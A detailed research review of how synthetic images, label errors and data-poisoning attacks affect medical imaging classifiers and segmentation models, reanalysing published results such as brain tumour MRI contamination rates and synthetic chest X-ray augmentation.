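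The idea that poisoning can work through shortcuts dates from 2021. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that add nearly invisible patterns to training photographs without changing the labels. The patterns in four leading attacks were so simple that a linear model, which just adds up weighted pixel values, could recover the labels from the patterns alone with at least 91.5% accuracy, compared with 49.9% from the clean photographs. To check that this simplicity caused the harm, the researchers made their own simple patterns without using the earlier attack methods. A network trained on photographs with these patterns scored 13.5% on clean ones, down from 94.7% and close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

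Those results required altering every training image. When Yu and colleagues altered a random 80% instead, the network scored 86.3%, almost the same as the 86.5% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered images added almost nothing to its accuracy but did no harm, probably because the shortcut doesn't help with the clean images, so the network has to learn what the objects look like to classify them correctly. When they altered every image in one class and none in the others, leaving that class with no clean examples, accuracy on it fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the rest stayed at 94.7%.

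Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Simplicity*, found the same dependence in medical images. They trained a network to tell two-chamber views of the heart from four-chamber views in ultrasound images, using 400 training images of each. Half of the 800 images were always synthetic, and only their division between the two views changed. When each view was half real and half synthetic, the network did well on both. When all the two-chamber images were real and all the four-chamber images were synthetic, accuracy on real four-chamber images fell almost to zero, because the network had learned to tell real from synthetic. The contamination rate was 50% throughout and the labels were correct, so neither could have caused the difference.

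This shortcut is therefore a serious risk mainly where nearly all examples of a condition are fake. A developer who generates most of the images of a rare disease comes close to that situation, while one who adds a few fake pneumonias to thousands of real ones does not. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) likewise predicts that the risk of learning source-specific signals will grow with the proportion of synthetic images.

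### Models that learn the scanner or the hospital

Real scans contain similar shortcuts, because each scanner and hospital leaves distinctive traces in its images. In the liver data, 38% of the patients on scanner A had cirrhosis, compared with 61% on B1 and 52% on B2, so a model that recognises the scanner can use it to help predict the diagnosis. Pritha and colleagues found that a simple classifier could reliably identify the scanner from the features that their diagnostic models used, with AUROCs of 0.935 to 0.998.

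They then compared a classifier built on hand-designed measurements with a neural network. They measured how often each model ranked the sicker of two patients from the same scanner higher, where guessing gives 0.5. On scanners included in training, the two did about equally well, with the hand-designed classifier at 0.723 and the network at 0.750. On scanners kept out of training, the classifier fell to 0.561 and the network to 0.646, so some of what both models had learned did not help on new scanners.

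Not all of that loss can be blamed on scanner recognition. Across 13 sets of features, those that revealed the scanner more clearly did not perform significantly worse on new scanners. Penalising the neural network for encoding the scanner didn't help either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a model can encode the hospital without relying on it. It cites a study of tissue images in which an adjustment reduced the AUROC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Similarly, a detector that recognises fake CT slices proves that a shortcut is available, but not that a diagnostic model will use it.

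### A change in the mix of diseases and patients

Fakes can distort a model even if they are perfect and truthfully labelled. A well-calibrated score depends on the image and on how common the disease was in training:

odds of disease = (how much more common this appearance is in sick people than in healthy ones) × (sick people ÷ healthy people in the training set).

Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a faint shadow is 12 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds that a patient with the shadow has the disease are 12 × 200/9,800, or 0.245, which corresponds to a score of about 0.20. If a developer adds 2,250 realistic fakes, the proportion of training cases labeled with the disease rises from 2% to 20%. The odds become 12 × 1/4, or 3, and the same shadow scores 0.75. A clinic with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag every patient with the shadow,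 even though the model has learned nothing false about what the disease looks like.

The liver study shows that a fixed threshold can work poorly for a new group of patients. With a threshold of 0.5, the neural network correctly classified 39.1% of the patients on scanner B1 as having or not having cirrhosis, no better than if it had labeled them all free of the disease. With a threshold chosen using those patients' own diagnoses, it classified 73.9% correctly.

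*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model learns a separate disease rate for each group it can recognise. If the model in the example can tell fakes from real scans, it would correctly learn that all the fakes show disease and that 2% of real patients have it. But if the real scans include no sick patients, it learns a rate of zero for real people, which is how the heart ultrasound network failed.

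Fake scans can also change how common each form of a disease is in the training data. If a generator makes only large, typical nodules, small ones become a smaller share of the "nodule" class. The model can still learn from the small nodules if the developer keeps all the real scans, but replacing real scans with fakes can remove them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested full replacement by training each generation of language models only on reports written by the previous one. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled radiology reports. This is a worst case, and it concerns written reports rather than scans.

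### Why realism cuts both ways

More convincing fakes should do more harm when their labels are false, because they raise r and therefore q, but less harm when their labels are truthful. Truthfully labelled fakes that pass for real act as extra examples of the disease, up to mr of them, while the rest are wasted or help the model learn a shortcut. A developer with 100 real nodules and 200 truthfully labelled fakes has the equivalent of at most 300 real examples if r is 1, and at most 120 if r is 0.1. The true gain is smaller, because a generator trained on those 100 nodules can't add as much information as 200 new patients would.

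Limited evidence supports the truthful half of this prediction. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) compares two generators by training a classifier of 19 conditions on the images from each. The classifier trained on images from the generator with the better FID (40.8 against 72.7) had the higher F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, at 0.47 against 0.43. A classifier trained on real images scored 0.72. *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* (2026) found no benefit from blurry fakes with FIDs of roughly 200 to 315, though it ran each condition only once. The support for the false-label half comes from the derivation and from the experiments with mislabelled real images, which tested only r = 1.

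The common measures of realism are poor substitutes for r. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, used the FID to select training images from a pool of 275,472 fakes. The selected images produced the best classifier for blood-vessel lesions, but for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, they worked no better than randomly selected ones. Doctors' judgements are no more reliable, because r depends on what the network can distinguish. If a network could tell the *Jekyll* X-rays from real ones as well as the detection software did, r would be close to zero, and false labels on those X-rays would do little harm.

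## How far does performance fall as the share of fake images rises?

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a medical imaging model responds to a rising share of fakes. They trained six versions of a U-Net to outline brain tumours, with generated MRI scans making up between 0 and 83.33% of the training data, and tested each version on real scans. The version trained on the most fakes did clearly worse than the one trained only on real scans, but the experiment can't establish whether the fakes caused the drop. In studies of other kinds of contamination, the same rate can do no harm or severe harm.

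### Brain tumour scans with up to 83% fakes

The 150 real scans came from BraTS 2021, a public collection of brain tumour MRI. The patients had received a contrast agent, which brightens part of the tumour, and the masks outline the bright part. Li and colleagues generated 150 fakes with a GAN they had trained on 660 pairs of CT and MRI scans to turn a CT scan into an imitation of a contrast-enhanced MRI scan.

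| Fake share | Dice | Jaccard | Sensitivity | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8939 ± 0.1243 | 0.8184 ± 0.1546 | 0.9136 ± 0.1578 | 0.9983 ± 0.0011 |
| 16.67% | 0.8650 ± 0.2072 | 0.7937 ± 0.2151 | 0.8790 ± 0.2390 | 0.9638 ± 0.1854 |
| 33.33% | 0.8937 ± 0.0722 | 0.8145 ± 0.1071 | 0.9191 ± 0.1173 | 0.9981 ± 0.0013 |
| 50.00% | 0.8572 ± 0.1580 | 0.7738 ± 0.1810 | 0.9292 ± 0.1208 | 0.9979 ± 0.0011 |
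| 66.67% | 0.8146 ± 0.2457 | 0.7360 ± 0.2458 | 0.8328 ± 0.2817 | 0.9978 ± 0.0013 |
| 83.33% | 0.7474 ± 0.2650 | 0.6486 ± 0.2579 | 0.7577 ± 0.3054 | 0.9967 ± 0.0020 |

The Jaccard index is the number of pixels in both outlines divided by the number in either, so errors lower it more than they lower Dice. The figures after ± are probably standard deviations across the test patients.

Li and colleagues conclude that performance is relatively stable up to a fake share of one third and degrades severely from one half upward. In the abstract, they report a drop in Dice from 0.8937 at 33.33% to 0.7474 at 83.33%, but omit the lower score at 16.67%. They also write there that pixel accuracy fell in a similar way, although in the results section they call the effect on accuracy negligible.

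"Severe" is too strong for the 50% model. Its Dice score is only 0.037 below that of the uncontaminated model, and its sensitivity is the highest in the table. It finds more of the tumour but overlaps with it less, so it is probably marking more healthy tissue as tumour. At the two highest rates, the U-Net also missed more of the tumour.

### The odd result at 16.67%

The scores don't fall steadily. The model trained on 16.67% fake images did worse than the one trained on 33.33%, and its pixel accuracy varied about a hundred times as much between patients as the other models' did.

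A single failed test case would explain both oddities. Suppose 28 of 29 test patients had a pixel accuracy of 0.9983, the uncontaminated model's average, and the other had an accuracy of zero. The mean would be 28 × 0.9983/29, or 0.964, and the standard deviation would be 0.185. Both match the table. If the failed patient also scored zero for Dice and sensitivity, the other 28 would have averaged 0.8650 × 29/28, or 0.896, for Dice and 0.910 for sensitivity, close to the uncontaminated model's 0.894 and 0.914.

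A segmentation model could hardly produce such a case, because it would have to miss the whole tumour (zero sensitivity) and mark every healthy pixel as tumour (zero pixel accuracy). A more likely cause is a failed calculation that was included in the average as a row of zeros. This is an inference from averages, since Li and colleagues don't list individual patients' scores. If it is right, the fakes did not cause the dip at 16.67%, and the curve is flat up to one third, which supports the claim that low rates did little harm.

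### How much of the decline could be chance?

The estimate of 29 test patients also gives a rough idea of how precise the scores are. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. For Dice, it is about 0.023 for the uncontaminated model and 0.049 for the one trained on 83.33% fakes, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.054. The measured difference was 0.147, or 2.7 standard errors, so chance in the choice of test patients is unlikely to explain it. The difference from the uncontaminated model was only 1.6 standard errors at 66.67% fakes and 1.0 at 50%. These calculations assume the two sets of scores are independent. If every model was tested on the same patients, comparing the models patient by patient would be more precise.

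Training adds a second source of chance. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and processes the training examples in random order, so two networks trained on the same scans can get different scores. Li and colleagues report one set of results per rate and don't mention repeating any run. Three to five runs at each rate would have shown how much scores vary on the same data.

The standard deviations also suggest that the decline was uneven. The spread in Dice roughly doubled, whereas it would have stayed near 0.12 if every patient's outline had become slightly worse. At 66.67%, for example, two completely missed tumours and an average of 0.875 for the other 27 patients would reproduce both the mean and the standard deviation, though other combinations would fit too. The average Dice score can't show whether every outline is slightly inaccurate or a few tumours are missed,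 a difference that matters greatly to patients.

### Too many fakes or too few real scans?

The rates correspond to 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 fakes in a training set of 150, so the fakes probably replaced real scans. The model trained at the highest rate would then have had only 25 real scans. If the test patients came from the same 150, it would have had fewer, for instance 20 in a training set of 120.

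The missing control is a U-Net trained on only those 25 real scans. If it also scored about 0.75, the 125 fakes had no effect. A higher score would mean the fakes did harm, and a lower score would mean they helped, even though the model trained with them did worse than the one trained on 150 real scans. The published results are compatible with all three outcomes. Running the same control at every contamination rate would show whether the fakes do harm and at what rate the harm begins.

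When Yu and colleagues altered 80% of the photographs in a training set, a network trained on only the untouched 20% did no better than one trained on the full set. Without this control, they could have mistaken the effect of having fewer clean images for successful poisoning.

### Where did the fake tumours' masks come from?

A U-Net needs a mask for each scan it trains on, and the BraTS masks belong to the real scans. Li and colleagues don't say how they obtained masks for the fakes. Their algorithm applies the generator to the BraTS collection, but their appendix shows fake MRI scans made from real CT scans. If those CT scans came from other patients, the BraTS masks would not fit the fakes.

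The conclusion depends heavily on this missing detail. If the CT scans showed no tumours and the fakes had empty masks, the labels were truthful but the mix of patients changed, with fewer examples of tumours as the fake share rose. If the fakes had masks borrowed from BraTS patients, the labels were false and the U-Net learned to outline tumours where there were none. If someone outlined real tumours that survived the conversion from CT, the labels may have been nearly right, and this was ordinary use of synthetic data. Without knowing which applies, nobody can work out the local contamination share (the falsely labelled share of images that look like a particular finding).

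In a 2025 workshop paper, Li and colleagues show a few sample fakes but report no measure of realism, such as an FID or a reader test. Their results apply to one generator of unknown quality and to masks of unknown origin. They support the abstract's advice that developers should check synthetic scans before training on them. The results don't establish that training is safe when up to one third of the images are fake, or that it becomes dangerous at one half.

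### Label errors and altered photographs at known rates

Experiments that change labels but keep every image avoid confusing the effect of added fakes with the effect of lost real data. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave 5%, 10% or 20% of training images a randomly chosen wrong label. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. None of the images were medical, and none of the models were neural networks of the kind used to read scans. Two of the models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, add up weighted pixel values, and the third, a random forest, combines 100 decision trees.

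Ma and colleagues used microscope images of colorectal tissue to compare random label errors with errors between similar-looking classes.

A third kind of contamination adds faint patterns to the images without changing their labels. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) tests three such attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacks change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. They are meant to stop people from training models on photographs without permission, but in principle they could spoil a hospital's data in the same way.

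| Contamination | Medical images? | Score by contamination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake MRI scans (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Dice 0.894 at 0%, 0.857 at 50%, 0.747 at 83% |
| Random wrong labels (Ma and colleagues) | Yes | Accuracy 94.4% at 20%, 93.8% at 50% |
| Wrong labels between similar classes (Ma and colleagues) | Yes | Accuracy 93.3% at 20%, 76.6% at 50% |
| Random wrong labels on digits, logistic regression (Khan and Abusager) | No | Accuracy 90.1% at 0%, 87.7% at 5%, 85.9% at 10%, 83.0% at 20% |
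| Random wrong labels on digits, random forest (Khan and Abusager) | No | Accuracy 94.8% at 0%, 94.2% at 5%, 94.4% at 10%, 94.0% at 20% |
| Faint patterns on photographs, range of three attacks (Wang, Zhu and Gao) | No | Accuracy 95.5% at 0%, 88–91% at 80%, 82–89% at 90%, 76–84% at 95%, 9–30% at 100% |

The scores come from different tasks, so comparing them is useful only within each row. Ma and colleagues' figures are the best accuracies reached during training.

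### Why the same rate does such different damage

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model. With 20% of digit labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7 percentage points of accuracy, while the random forest lost less than one. With the same share of wrong labels on the clothing images, the random forest lost 0.2 points. With 2,000 test images, chance can shift the forest's accuracy by about half a point on digits and somewhat more on clothing, so the wrong labels may not have hurt its accuracy at all.

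In theory, random errors at these rates don't change the best decision rule. Logistic regression still lost accuracy, probably because it had too few images to average out the errors. With 784 pixels per image and ten classes, it had 7,850 parameters to fit and only 8,000 training images. A hospital training a large neural network on a few hundred scans has far fewer images per parameter, although neural networks also resist noise in ways that linear models don't.

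Khan and Abusager's results also include an uneven curve like the one for the brain tumour scans. On clothing images, the linear support vector machine lost 6.6 points at a rate of 10% but only 6.0 at 20%. Khan and Abusager used one fixed random seed throughout, so the experiment is repeatable, but readers can't tell how much the result would vary with a different selection of wrong labels. An isolated dip in a series of single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

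The two rows for tissue images show that the direction of the errors matters more as the error rate rises. Real errors may be closer to the more harmful kind, because doctors tend to confuse diseases that look alike. Ma and colleagues also tested ten training methods, most designed to cope with wrong labels, on seven sets of medical images. Performance still dropped substantially when error rates were high or the errors came from real clinical labelling.

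With faint patterns, nearly all the damage occurs as the share of altered images rises through the last few percentage points to 100%. Accuracy was between 76% and 84% when 95% of the photographs were altered, but fell to between 9% and 30% when all of them were. The clean 5% contained 2,500 photographs, enough for a model to learn a good deal about ten kinds of object. In an archive of 1,000 scans, a clean 5% would be only 50 images, so it might preserve much less accuracy. Wang, Zhu and Gao note that attacks of this type usually have to alter the whole dataset, which makes them poorly suited to an attacker who can add only a few scans to a hospital's collection.

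Recovery was slower for models that first learn from unlabelled images. SimCLR, one such method, trains a network to recognise two differently cropped or recoloured versions of a picture as the same picture. Its accuracy was 91.3% on clean data, between 80% and 86% when 80% of the photographs carried the patterns, and between 70% and 77% when 95% did. A diagnostic model that first learns from unlabelled images might therefore be somewhat more vulnerable, but we can't estimate a rate for scans from results on small photographs.

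### When half the masks are wrong

The share of flawed masks is an even cruder measure of contamination than the share of wrong diagnoses, because a flawed mask can be off by a few pixels or miss a tumour completely.

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) used disagreements between real annotators rather than invented errors. Its six collections include lung CT, MRI, photographs of the retina and microscope images of the prostate. In most of them, one randomly chosen annotator drew the "noisy" mask, and the "clean" mask combines the outlines of several annotators. In one MRI collection, software drew the noisy masks and experts drew the clean ones. That collection is especially relevant to fake images, because a developer with thousands of generated scans would probably let software draw the masks.

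They simulated hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their scans, and varied which hospitals had noisy masks. Of the 2,121 lung CT samples, 1,059 have noisy masks in one arrangement, about half of the samples at every hospital. In another, 622 have noisy masks, all at two of the four hospitals. Both arrangements keep every scan in training, which avoids the main weakness of the brain tumour experiment.

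Bujotzek and colleagues found slight disagreements about lesion edges as well as missed or extra lesions, often in the same collection. A lung scan can count as noisy because a radiologist drew a nodule slightly too large or didn't mark it at all. These errors teach a model very different things, so the researchers measure edge errors and missed lesions separately, in addition to Dice. A test of fake tumours would need to do the same. They also found that the standard way of combining the hospitals' models, which doesn't try to correct for bad masks, was competitive with methods designed to do so.

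### Nightshade on skin images

The tool Nightshade lets artists make nearly invisible changes to their pictures to disrupt image generators trained on them without consent. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, applied it to a medical task. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to sort skin lesions into five classes, one of which is a type of skin cancer. The images came from ISIC 2020, a collection of more than 33,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions.

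They report that the classifier trained on poisoned images had lower precision (the share of its positive calls that are correct) and missed cases that the clean one found. But they present the damage only in charts and don't state how many images they altered, or what share of the training set, so we can't relate the damage to the contamination rate. The result would be much more alarming if they altered 2% of the images than if they altered all of them, which would be consistent with the photograph experiments, where attacks lost most of their effect once some data were clean.

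The study also mixes poisoning with evasion, and its percentages for how well various defences worked concern evasion.

The commentary *Navigating the unseen peril* predicts that Nightshade will harm diagnostic models much as it harms image generators. It cites a study in which 50 altered images distorted a generator's output and 300 corrupted it. Those numbers don't apply to a diagnostic classifier, such as one for skin lesions, because Nightshade attacks the link between a written prompt and the picture a generator produces, and the classifier doesn't use prompts.

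### Generated images with false labels

*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) cleanly tests generated images that carry false labels, which none of the experiments above does. It uses a GAN to produce harmful training images of handwritten digits. When these made up 4% of the training set, the classifier mistook 13.1% of 3s for 5s, up from 1.1%, while its overall error rose only slightly.

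The local contamination share helps explain why 4% was enough. If each digit makes up about a tenth of the real images and all the fakes resemble 3s, about 29% of the images that look like a 3 are fake. The simple formula predicts no errors below one half, but some real 3s already look a little like 5s, so a smaller share of fakes is enough to make the model misclassify them.

The study also tested general damage, holding fakes at 20% of training sets that ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 images. The damage shrank as the training set grew. The study's explanation is that a larger dataset makes learning more stable and limits untargeted attacks, while targeted ones can still succeed.

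The closest medical counterpart is a master's thesis from Thailand, *An Analysis of Deep Learning Model's Robustness against GANS-based Poisoning Attack* (Singkorapoom, 2022). Singkorapoom trained five well-known image classifiers on 14,057 real chest X-rays to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs. They scored between 93.1% and 94.6% on real test images. Singkorapoom then generated whole fake X-rays with a GAN, labelled the healthy ones "pneumonia" and the pneumonia ones "healthy", and used them to update the trained classifiers in batches of 64, up to a total of about 14,000 fakes. Singkorapoom repeated the procedure three times for each classifier.

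All five classifiers began to mistake healthy lungs for pneumonia after relatively few fakes were added. Sensitivity rose at first, because the classifiers labelled more X-rays as pneumonia, and fell only later. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the newest of the five designs, held up best on accuracy and sensitivity, and VGG16, an older one, did worst. The thesis gives these results as graphs.

Singkorapoom's updates contained only fakes, so the dose in this experiment is not a contamination rate, and every correction moved the classifier toward the false labels. Mixing 14,000 fakes into the original training set would have given a rate of about 50%, with real X-rays to counteract the false labels. The result is relevant to a hospital that keeps updating a model on new scans without including old ones, but has little relevance to a developer who trains a model from scratch on a collection with a few fakes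 in it.

*Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* tested poisoning of models that several participants train together to read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity rather than images. It measured the dose as the share of participants who were malicious, each of whom could corrupt many recordings. Untargeted attacks lowered accuracy from 88.87% to 33.87% at the highest number of malicious participants. The study rates targeted attacks as less successful because they lowered accuracy less, but a targeted attack may achieve the attacker's goal without lowering overall accuracy.

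### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have inserted fake lesions into real scans, given them false labels, and retrained a diagnostic model at several contamination rates. How much a small share of fake tumours would harm such a model, if at all, is therefore untested.

The materials for a test have existed for years. Mirsky and colleagues altered scans from LIDC-IDRI, a public lung CT collection that Bujotzek and colleagues also used for training. Mirsky's team added one to four fake nodules, averaging 14.4 mm across, to each healthy scan they tampered with, but they didn't train a new model on the altered scans.

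A convincing experiment would add fakes to the same set of real scans at every contamination rate. It would also repeat the series with the same fakes but truthful labels, because a difference between the two series at the same rate could come only from the labels. Several training runs at each rate would separate the effect of the fakes from chance. The number of real nodules matters as much as the number of fakes, so the experiment would have to vary both. It should also count missed nodules by size and type, since a model that misses only the kind of nodule in the fakes could still have a nearly perfect average score.

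## When do synthetic images help instead of harm?

Researchers have tested synthetic scans far more often as a remedy for scarce data than as a contaminant. The labels in these studies are meant to be truthful, so the results help separate the effect of fake images from that of false labels. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 such studies from January 2020 to September 2025. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones, with a median drop in Dice of 10.2%. Adding synthetic images to real ones produced median gains of 4.0% in AUROC, 5.3% in sensitivity and 1.2% in Dice.

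These gains are modest. If the percentages are relative changes, a 4.0% gain raises an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.83. The reported gains are probably too high, because only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) had a low risk of bias, and researchers have less reason to publish a failure. Most of the studies used GANs, so the medians may not apply to diffusion models.

### Half a million synthetic chest X-rays

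In the largest trial, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues introduced RoentGen-v2, a diffusion model that builds on RoentGen by also letting the user specify a patient's age, sex and race or ethnicity. They trained it on about 68,000 X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and used it to generate 565,154 X-rays. They then trained disease classifiers on different combinations of real and synthetic X-rays and tested them on real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and four other collections.

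| Test collection | AUROC, real only | AUROC, real and synthetic mixed | AUROC, synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

The mixed training set was 89% fake, but the classifier trained on it did as well on MIMIC-CXR as the one trained only on real X-rays, and better on three of the other collections. A high contamination rate is therefore not harmful in itself. Li and colleagues' tumour model did clearly worse when 83% of its training data was fake, but it probably had only about 25 real scans left, whereas Moroianu and colleagues kept all 66,760 of their real X-rays.

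Training on the synthetic X-rays first and then only on real ones worked best, probably because the final stage corrects any rule the model learned that holds for synthetic images but fails on real ones. The paper's abstract reports a 6.5% increase in accuracy, but that figure is the average relative gain in AUROC, and the average absolute gain is 0.045.

A classifier trained in this order needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,760. But the generator had already been trained on the full collection, so a hospital with only 10,000 X-rays might not do as well.

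In *Synthetically Enhanced*, Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2023) found smaller gains with another diffusion model. They added up to ten synthetic X-rays for each real one from CheXpert, a collection from California. AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.804 on other CheXpert patients and by about 0.02 on patients from two other hospitals.

They also found that such studies exaggerate the benefit when they test on patients whose images were used to train the generator, because the generator can pass on information about those patients. When they added the synthetic CheXpert images to real X-rays from Boston, the AUROC rose by 0.070 on CheXpert images that had been used to train the generator, but by only 0.043 on images that had not.

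### Large gains from small collections

Synthetic images seem to help most when real ones are scarce. In *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, Prakash, Valanarasu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1%, 10% or all of the real X-rays in several collections and added 2 to 25 times as many synthetic ones. The table gives the results they highlight for detecting pneumonia and outlining a collapsed lung.

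| Task and measure | Real data used | Real only | With synthetic images | Synthetic images per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, F1 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.154 | 25 |
| Pneumonia, F1 | 10% | 0.095 | 0.276 | 10 |
| Pneumonia, F1 | 100% | 0.326 | 0.344 | 2 |
| Collapsed lung, Dice | 1% | 0.048 | 0.060 | 25 |
| Collapsed lung, Dice | 10% | 0.057 | 0.196 | 10 |
| Collapsed lung, Dice | 100% | 0.320 | 0.334 | 2 |

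The pneumonia result is weaker evidence than it looks. An F1 score of 0.010 means the classifier hardly ever correctly diagnosed pneumonia. The synthetic images apparently all showed pneumonia, so adding them made it more common in the training data, which is enough to make the classifier diagnose it more often. If a fifth of the test patients had pneumonia, a classifier that diagnosed it in everyone would have an F1 score of 0.33, close to the best score in the table. The AUROC would have shown whether the classifier had become better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

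Prakash and colleagues also ran each setting only twice, and picking the best of several amounts of synthetic data favours lucky runs. The collapsed-lung result at 10% is harder to attribute to chance, since Dice more than tripled. But the model still outlined collapsed lungs badly, and using all the real images raised Dice to 0.320.

A similar pattern appears in CT scans. In *NodMAISI*, Tushar, Samei and colleagues (2025) built a generator that draws a lung nodule wherever a mask indicates one. They used its output to train a classifier that separates cancerous nodules from benign ones. With 10% of the real training data, synthetic nodules raised the AUROC on one test collection from 0.59 to 0.80. With all the real data, the AUROC was 0.86 with or without synthetic nodules.

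However, the "10%" condition did not test a real shortage of data, because the synthetic set was as large as the full real one and Tushar and colleagues made it from the full collection's nodule masks. It therefore carried information about patients whose scans they had supposedly withheld. The generator had also trained on about two thirds of the patients in one of the "external" test collections. On that collection, the gain at 10% was smaller, from 0.53 to 0.65.

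### Synthetic images against repeated real ones

A larger training set can improve a model simply because the model trains for longer. *Disentangling dataset size from synthetic diversity in tuberculosis chest X-ray classification* (Pink and Sykes, 2026) controlled for this by training every classifier for 4,000 steps. It compared training sets enlarged with synthetic X-rays to sets enlarged to the same size with copies of the real ones. The copies gave the best results, even though they add no information. High proportions of synthetic images made the classifier worse, especially if a GAN had produced them.

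When the number of training steps is fixed, adding synthetic images partly has the effect of replacing real ones. With five synthetic X-rays for each real one, only a sixth of the images in each step are real on average, so the classifier trains on each real image a sixth as often as it would without the synthetic ones. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* reports the same side effect. In its experiments, the benefit of synthetic images also depended on the classifier, and was clearest for one design trained on equal numbers of real and filtered synthetic images.

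In Pink and Sykes' study, the classifier trained on copies scored 0.998 out of 1 on the main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. That left almost no room for improvement, so the result doesn't prove that synthetic images are useless. They might have helped on a harder task. But the RoentGen-v2 trial didn't test repeated real X-rays in place of the synthetic ones, so some of its gain may have come from longer training.

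Another simple alternative is ordinary augmentation, which makes altered copies of real images, for example by changing their brightness or angle. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested several generators on pictures of simulated injuries. Some gave better results than the real images alone, but none consistently beat a standard augmentation method.

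### Crude lesions with exact masks

Some useful fakes need no image generator at all. Walsh, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *LesionSCynth*, wanted to help a segmentation model find multiple sclerosis lesions in MRI scans of the spinal cord, where they show up as bright patches. They took the outline of a real lesion, varied its shape slightly, placed it at a random height in a scan without lesions, and brightened the tissue inside:

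new brightness = old brightness × (1 + c).

They drew c at random from a distribution fitted to the real lesions in the training set. Across their whole dataset, lesions averaged 17% brighter than the surrounding tissue. The mask is exact because it marks the same pixels that the software brightens.

The table shows the results with 17 real scans that contained lesions. The FROC score is the share of lesions found, averaged over five settings that allow between 0.25 and 3 false alarms per scan. CarveMix and LesionMix are earlier methods that copy lesions from one patient's scan into another's.

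| Training data | FROC, settings chosen on validation scans | FROC, best settings on test scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans, half of them without lesions | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Real scans with lesions only | 0.439 | 0.455 |
| Real lesions and CarveMix copies | 0.405 | 0.408 |
| Real lesions and LesionMix copies | 0.404 | 0.432 |
| Real lesions and LesionSCynth lesions | 0.460 | 0.523 |
| LesionSCynth lesions only | 0.224 | 0.249 |

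The improvement from 0.46 to 0.52 reported in the paper's abstract comes from the right-hand column. Those scores use whichever of four settings did best on the test scans, an advantage no hospital would have. With settings chosen fairly, the score rises only from 0.439 to 0.460, which isn't statistically significant. Other measures support a real benefit. At one false alarm per scan, the model trained with synthetic lesions found 52% of lesions, compared with 42% for the model trained on real lesions alone. But with 145 real scans, the best model trained only on real scans and the model trained with synthetic lesions both found 59%.

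Walsh and colleagues also tried making the lesions more realistic, by making each one brightest at its centre and smoothing its texture, but this did not help. The score at the best settings was 0.525 with plain brightening, 0.532 with the brighter centre and 0.523 with both refinements, and these differences are well within chance. Variety seemed to matter more. The score was 0.434 with one lesion shape and one brightness in many positions, and 0.482 with varied shapes and brightness in the original positions.

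This complicates the prediction that more convincing fakes help more when they are correctly labeled. A fake lesion may only need to resemble a real one in the features the model uses to find lesions, and in these scans that may mostly mean extra brightness. But the model trained only on synthetic lesions did very badly, so the fakes clearly lacked something the real ones have.

The copied lesions had real texture but could end up with false labels. Scans differ in brightness, so a patch that is bright in one patient's scan can be darker than its surroundings when pasted into another's, while the mask still marks it as a lesion. Copying worked better once there were many real lesions to copy. With 145 real scans, LesionMix scored highest of all the methods in the study.

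### Do better-looking images train better models?

If realism has only a limited effect, measures of realism should predict usefulness poorly. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) compared three generators on two types of retinal image and found that neither FID nor related measures reliably predicted how much the images helped. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025), also on retinal images, found some relationship between FID and usefulness, but it tested only one kind of GAN.

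The FID may work better for comparing versions of one generator than for comparing different designs. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* compared two versions of the same design, trained from different starting points, and the version with the lower FID also yielded the better classifier. Pink and Sykes compared a GAN with a diffusion model, and the diffusion model had the better FID and did less damage at high doses. However, neither generator's images worked better than copies of the real ones.

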